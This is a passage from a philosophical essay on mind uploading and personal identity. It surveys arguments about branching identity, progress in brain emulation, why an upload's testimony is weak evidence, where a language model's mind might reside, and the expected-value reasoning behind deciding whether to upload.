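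Defenders of branching identity, such as Michael Cerullo, Wiley and Koene, accept that one person can become two. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, compares this to a cell that divides into two, neither of which is the original. He mainly argues against the familiar claim that "you will still be looking out of your old eyes afterwards, so the procedure will have failed, and the upload will be just a copy." Wiley objects that this claim already uses "you" to mean the person with the old body. If B is the person with the old body and U is the upload, then B remembers deciding to upload and reports that it didn't work, while U remembers the same decision and reports that it did. Someone who believes B and dismisses U needs a reason that doesn't assume B is the one who made the decision.

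Wiley is right about this, and an animalist can give such a reason, namely that B is the same organism. It is less clear that Wiley has shown the two to be equal. He points out that a child who falls asleep in the car and wakes up in bed has changed places without any experience of moving, and nobody thinks another child has replaced her. So a sudden change of scene doesn't show whether U is the original or someone new.

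His positive account treats personal identity as a type, which different bodies can instantiate. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also uses the distinction between types and their instances to allow for branching. Wiley says that B and U start as two instances of one type and become different types as soon as their states diverge. But Dave's own state changes whenever he has a new thought, so by this standard he would become a different person each time. To avoid this, Wiley has to say that one type can descend from another. But B and U both descend from Dave without being identical to each other, so descent is not identity, and Wiley's view comes close to Parfit's.

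### Doubts on any theory of what we are

In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) considers what an uploaded person could be: an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, a simulated object, or nothing at all, if there are no selves. He finds problems with each account. He adds that whichever account is true of us before uploading, it seems doubtful that copying our mental states to a computer could move us there.

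The doubt is well founded for most of these accounts. If we are organisms or brains, we stay behind, and nobody has any idea why a soul would follow a scan. If we are patterns, copying might put us in the computer, but it would also put us in every other copy, and we would still need to answer Olson's question of how a pattern could think. But if there are no selves, uploading can neither move anyone nor leave anyone behind, so a person who accepted this view would have no reason to fear the procedure as a kind of death.

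Wang (2026) argues that if an upload lacks consciousness, its continuation is meaningless, and that if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". The second claim is about identity, and it doesn't follow from the upload being conscious. Wang bases it on the idea that a consciousness is bound to the particular thing that realises it. Optimists deny this idea.

### Setting the verdicts aside

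Several of these arguments include a verdict about an event that no one has witnessed. Someone who thinks such verdicts are poor evidence can remove them and see what is left of each argument.

| Argument | Verdict about a case nobody has met | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the original alive shows that the upload isn't Dave | BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't | If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave lives, killing BioDave won't make him Dave |
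| Dave survives gradual replacement | He survives each small step | If he survives every step, he survives them all |
| He therefore survives instant replacement | Speed makes no difference to his survival | A demand that anyone who treats the two differently should say why |
| Replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent | No one could partly survive, or be lost at one exact speed or distance | The same demand |
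| Only gradual replacement is survivable | A person would survive as a bare working brain | The difference in immanent causation, but not its importance for persons |
| A transfer of information can't move a material thing | None about persons | Nearly all of it, if we are ordinary material things |
| Uploading doesn't preserve what matters | It would be better for Olson if the computer person were tortured | Very little |
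| Only an abstract object can be uploaded | None; it relies on judgements about books, paintings and faxes | All of it, but it doesn't say whether we are abstract |
| A scan can be used twice, so uploading never moves anyone | Two uploads would be two people with equal claims | One person can't be identical to two |
| Both successors continue the original | B and U have equal claims to be the original | The charge that "just a copy" assumes what it should prove |
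| Uploading is doubtful whatever we are | Possibly that copying mental states wouldn't move us, unless a theory of what we are supports it | The objections to particular accounts of uploaded persons |

The table separates verdicts from general principles, such as the principle that whether I survive can't depend on what happens to someone else. These principles can also be wrong, but showing that people judge strange cases unreliably doesn't refute them. The principle about material things gets most of its support from cars, statues and other familiar objects, but Weber also appeals to a case no one has seen, a tree whose cells are all replaced in an instant.

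Without verdicts about imaginary cases, there is little positive reason to expect to survive scan-and-copy. That hope depends mostly on a wide form of the psychological view, and much of that view's appeal comes from stories about people changing bodies. Optimists who fall back on Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters face the same problem if they rely on his fission argument, because it also begins with a verdict about a transplant.

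The conviction that an upload would be only a copy also loses support. People often reach it by imagining themselves still in the old body, looking at a stranger on a screen. Like the optimist's verdict, theirs rests on an imagined case and is no more stable. In the experiments by De Freitas and Rips, participants sided with a copy far more often after reading what it was like to wake up as one. *Putting your money where your self is* also found that whether people gave inconsistent answers about two successors depended partly on the relative strength of the successors' claims. And destructive uploading, the kind that would matter to a dying patient, leaves no one in the old body whose view people could imagine.

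Optimists about scan-and-copy lose more than their opponents, however. Olson can still argue that we are the thinking animals located where we are, and that an animal can't travel as information. The optimists have no comparably strong argument that avoids strange cases. So someone who consistently distrusts verdicts about such cases should probably think that scan-and-copy is more likely to end a person's life than to prolong it, though with much less confidence than people usually have when they say "it would just be a copy". Gradual replacement inside the skull is harder to judge. We know from real cases that patients survive with artificial hips and heart valves, but no one has yet seen an organ turn into a machine cell by cell.

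## What actual copies could and could not show

If an upload remembered a patient's life and said it was her, optimists would probably take this as proof that she had survived, and pessimists would say it was an excellent copy. A real upload would answer several questions that imagined ones leave open, but it could show whether the patient had survived only if the rival theories made different predictions about it.

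### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody is close to trying this with a human being. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary is a simulation. It might imitate her style well, but if someone asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. By this standard, reconstructing someone from videos and writings, one of the methods Chalmers considers, would produce only a simulation.

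To emulate a brain, researchers need to know how it is wired and how its neurons behave. They make a wiring map, or connectome, by slicing a preserved brain and imaging each slice. By 2025 they had complete maps for a small worm and for the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain was a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neurons' activity is harder still, because the animal has to be alive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one had individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time.

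In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map so far. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers soon had it running the video game Doom.

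Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these demonstrations were not uploads. Most of those he could check did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had practised a single track so heavily that it made little use of what it saw. A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. A 2024 model that gave every neuron in a fly's brain the same properties could still reproduce some simple behaviour.

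A human brain emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. It is also uncertain whether a connectome would be enough for a mind, and *Everything and More*, a paper in the Journal of Philosophy, argues that this depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right. It is plausible that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in reasoning and action, but less plausible that the same is true of the experience of seeing green.

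Some people are already planning for emulation. Biostasis practitioners preserve bodies or brains in the hope that future technology can revive the people. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The questionnaire also covered whether the best possible emulation would be revival and allow experience to continue.

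| Answer | Share of the 22 |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 59% |
| Lean towards thinking it would | 14% |
| Unsure | 5% |
| Lean towards thinking it would not | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 18% |

The philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey were much more doubtful about uploading. The practitioners know far more about preserving brains, but they can't tell from that whether an emulation would be the person who died. They are also a small group who chose this field, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such people are likely to be optimistic about it.

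### Why an upload's testimony would not settle the matter

One respondent to the survey wrote that "Identity is as identity does." The respondent added that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn that they were running on a computer. So what an upload says about its survival depends on what the original believed, and the upload would say the same thing whether or not it was the original.

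Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to revise a degree of confidence in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Suppose your credence, or degree of confidence, that Dave would survive scan-and-copy uploading is 0.3. DigiDave wakes up and says "I survived." Let S be the hypothesis that DigiDave is Dave, and R his report. Then

P(S | R) = P(R | S) × P(S) / [P(R | S) × P(S) + P(R | not S) × P(not S)].

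If a faithful copy is certain to give the report either way, the new credence is

(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The credence stays at 0.3 even if the upload's report that he survived isn't certain. If the report has a 90% chance on each hypothesis, the calculation is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3. A thousand uploads who all said they had survived wouldn't change the credence, and neither would one who said he was only a copy.

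Testimony would count as evidence if some theory predicted that the upload would say something else. Someone who thinks our memories are stored in a soul, which a scanner can't record, should expect DigiDave to wake up remembering nothing of Dave's life. DigiDave's fluent recollections would rule this theory out. If it accounted for 0.1 of your original 0.7 credence in Dave's death, your credence in survival would rise from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. Animalism, the psychological view and the belief in a featureless soul would all remain, and more uploads with good memories wouldn't help you decide between them, because none of them predicts that an upload will forget.

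Asking uploads whether they are conscious raises a similar problem. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that a machine built to behave as we do would insist that it was conscious even if it was not. He also considers a test in which surgeons replace only the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic, then ask her whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels different. She might notice no difference even if the implant had no thoughts, because it would still send its answers to the conscious part of her mind.

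### What copies could show

An upload could show whether memory survives copying. Before the scan, Dave could write down something he had never told anyone and seal the note. If DigiDave could say what was in the note, at least one memory would have survived. A simulation built from Dave's emails could do the same only by luck.

Character is harder to test, but Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a measure for AI systems that imitate particular people. A judge talks to the person and the clone and tries to tell which is which. If the judge is right a fraction *a* of the time, the clone's score is

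1 − |2a − 1|.

A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives the clone a perfect score of 1. If the judge is right three times out of four, the score is 0.5. The result depends on the judge and the length of the test, since a clone that fools a stranger for ten minutes may not fool a spouse for a year. Brunet also points out that a clone shouldn't have to do exactly what the original does next. Dave would have turned out differently if he had missed a train or met someone new, so a good clone should match the range of ways Dave might have turned out.

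Even a perfect score would leave the question of identity open. Two clones could both achieve one, and they could not both be Dave.

We could also observe how people treated actual copies, including whether Dave's wife welcomed DigiDave home, whether a court let him keep the house, and whether their attitudes lasted. But more favourable attitudes would be weak evidence that people survive uploading, because those who thought destructive uploading was fatal would mostly refuse it unless they had little to lose. Most uploads would therefore inherit the belief that people survive the process. In a society with many uploads, most voters might be sure of this even if nobody had ever survived. Conventionalists such as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could give these attitudes more weight, since they think that what a person anticipates and plans for helps to determine what she can survive.

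### Language models that run in many places

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are already copied routinely. A model depends on its weights, a huge set of numbers fixed by training, and a company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines to hold many conversations at once. It can also copy a conversation halfway through and continue it in two directions, which gives two conversations with the same past. Parfit had to imagine a similar case, in which surgeons divide a brain.

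Philosophers disagree about whether language models have minds, but those who take the possibility seriously need to say what the mind would belong to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to something with at least "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", and that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare his proposal, the thread, with three other candidates. These are the model itself, as defined by its weights, the hardware running the model, and the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines run it.

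| Candidate | A thousand conversations at once | A conversation moves to another data centre | A different model takes over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One subject | Same subject | New subject |
| The hardware | Depends on the number of machines | New subject | New subject, even on the same machine |
| The virtual instance | A thousand subjects | Same subject | New subject |
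| The thread | A thousand subjects | Same subject | Same subject |

The weights are an unpromising candidate because they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one machine may handle many conversations in parallel, and successive replies in a single conversation may come from machines in New York, Texas and California. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on such mechanical matters and leaves out what experience, if any, the system has.

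Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. He thinks chatbots create the illusion of a companion who is present throughout the conversation, when there are only separate bursts of processing linked by a transcript. In his analogy, a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment doesn't have one doctor just because each reads detailed notes left by the last. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that Birch overlooks how much each step of processing depends on earlier ones. It argues that this dependence could be enough for continuity on Parfit's widest version of the psychological view, which allows continuity to have any cause.

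Beckmann and Butlin also think the links are richer than a transcript. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores information that it can use when processing later tokens. In one fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. They prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a new model that takes over a conversation doesn't inherit these links.

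Birch could answer that the stored information adds nothing to the transcript and the weights, because a machine that lost it could recompute it from them. The importance of this depends on whether a subject can survive having its states rebuilt from a record. Weber would say that a statue rebuilt from its own dust is a replica, while a defender of the widest psychological view would see no difference. So the debate about uploading reappears even where engineers can inspect every number, which suggests that missing details about the brain didn't cause the original disagreement.

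Our verdicts about human beings are a poor guide to these systems. We cannot use animalism to decide which of the candidates is the subject, because no organism is present. Readers also judge fission cases against the fact that people ordinarily have one body and one future, which is not true of a conversation that anyone can copy. If Johnston and Gendler are right that the concept of a person already applies poorly to Brownson, it should apply even more poorly to these systems.

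Conclusions about software also don't transfer easily to us. A conversation may survive a move between data centres because it is a pattern of processing, as a novel survives in a new printing, but it doesn't follow that Dave is a pattern. Even for software, there might not be a single answer to what the subject is. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it could instead be a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, either within one conversation or across all the conversations it appears in. In the second case, one subject would be in thousands of places at once, whereas most philosophers refuse to say that Derek is one person on both Venus and Mars.

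We can't settle this by asking the systems what they are. *The Artificial Self* reports that AI systems can identify with a persona or a whole family of models, and that instructing one to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A language model's statements about itself may reflect the last instruction it received, whereas DigiDave's would at least reflect what Dave believed.

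### Choosing without knowing

People may have to decide about uploading before philosophers agree on anything. Consider a patient who has one year to live. She can keep that year, or give it up now for destructive uploading, after which the upload would run for 50 years. Assume for the moment that the upload would certainly be conscious and that each of its years would be as good as one of hers. If *p* is her credence that she would survive, uploading gives her an expected 50*p* years. The two options are equally good when

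50p = 1, so p = 0.02.

So being fairly confident that the upload would be somebody else isn't enough to make the gamble a bad one. Even if she is 95% sure of it, she does better on average by accepting. She could still reasonably refuse, since many people would not exchange a certain year for a small chance of 50.

The other assumptions matter just as much. If there is only a 50% chance that the upload would be conscious, she needs a credence of 4% that a conscious upload would be her. Its life might also be bad. If there is a one in four chance that each of its years would be as bad as an ordinary year is good, the expected value of a year falls by half, and the credence she needs doubles to 8%. If that chance reaches one half, the expected value is zero and no credence is high enough.

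Someone who controlled the computer might treat the upload far worse than that. A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* mentions the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. If such outcomes made the expected value of the upload's life negative, a patient who was more confident of surviving as the upload would have a stronger reason to refuse, because they would expect to be the one who suffered with greater probability. McKenzie and colleagues similarly observe that worries about who runs the computer may be more pressing for people who think the emulation would be them.

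The calculation changes again if Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters. Let *m* be the amount of concern that the patient has reason to feel for a conscious upload that isn't her, as a fraction of her concern for herself. If the upload's life would be good, uploading is then worth

50 × [p + (1 − p) × m]

years to her. With *m* at 0.1, it is worth five years even if she is certain that she would not survive. Parfit would put *m* close to 1, and the question of survival would then hardly affect her decision. Olson, who would much prefer kidnappers to torture the person in the computer, would put it near 0. If she is unsure who is right, she can use a value in between.

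Agar thinks most people should refuse to upload. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, a person who uploads and destroys her brain has killed herself and left an unconscious machine behind. If he is wrong, she gains a longer life and a far more powerful mind. Agar thinks even someone 80% confident that computers can think should decline.

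Agar expects medicine to extend healthy life greatly before uploading is possible, so a typical candidate would be risking centuries of life rather than one last year. She could also have many improvements while keeping her brain, and he doubts that the further benefits of uploading would mean much to her. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million satisfies most of their desires. If her mind became much more powerful, she might even stop caring about her children. Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, so he need not object to uploading for the patient with one year left.

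Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might result in death can't guide action, because too many ordinary actions might. This is a good objection to Agar's strongest claim, that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain it will succeed. But Agar's argument about gains and losses doesn't need that rule. If a healthy candidate is 80% confident of success, uploading is worthwhile on average only if an uploaded life would be more than 1.25 times as valuable to her as the biological life she would give up. Agar has to show that it would not be that valuable, and his remarks about money and children make this plausible for some people but not for everyone.

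His wager would be stronger if it included doubts about identity. He considers an upload that is conscious and is the original person, and one that is not conscious. The upload could also be conscious but be somebody else. If the candidate thinks the upload has an 80% chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 30% chance of being her, she gives herself only a 24% chance of surviving. If identity is what matters to her, an uploaded life would have to be worth more than four times her present one to justify uploading.
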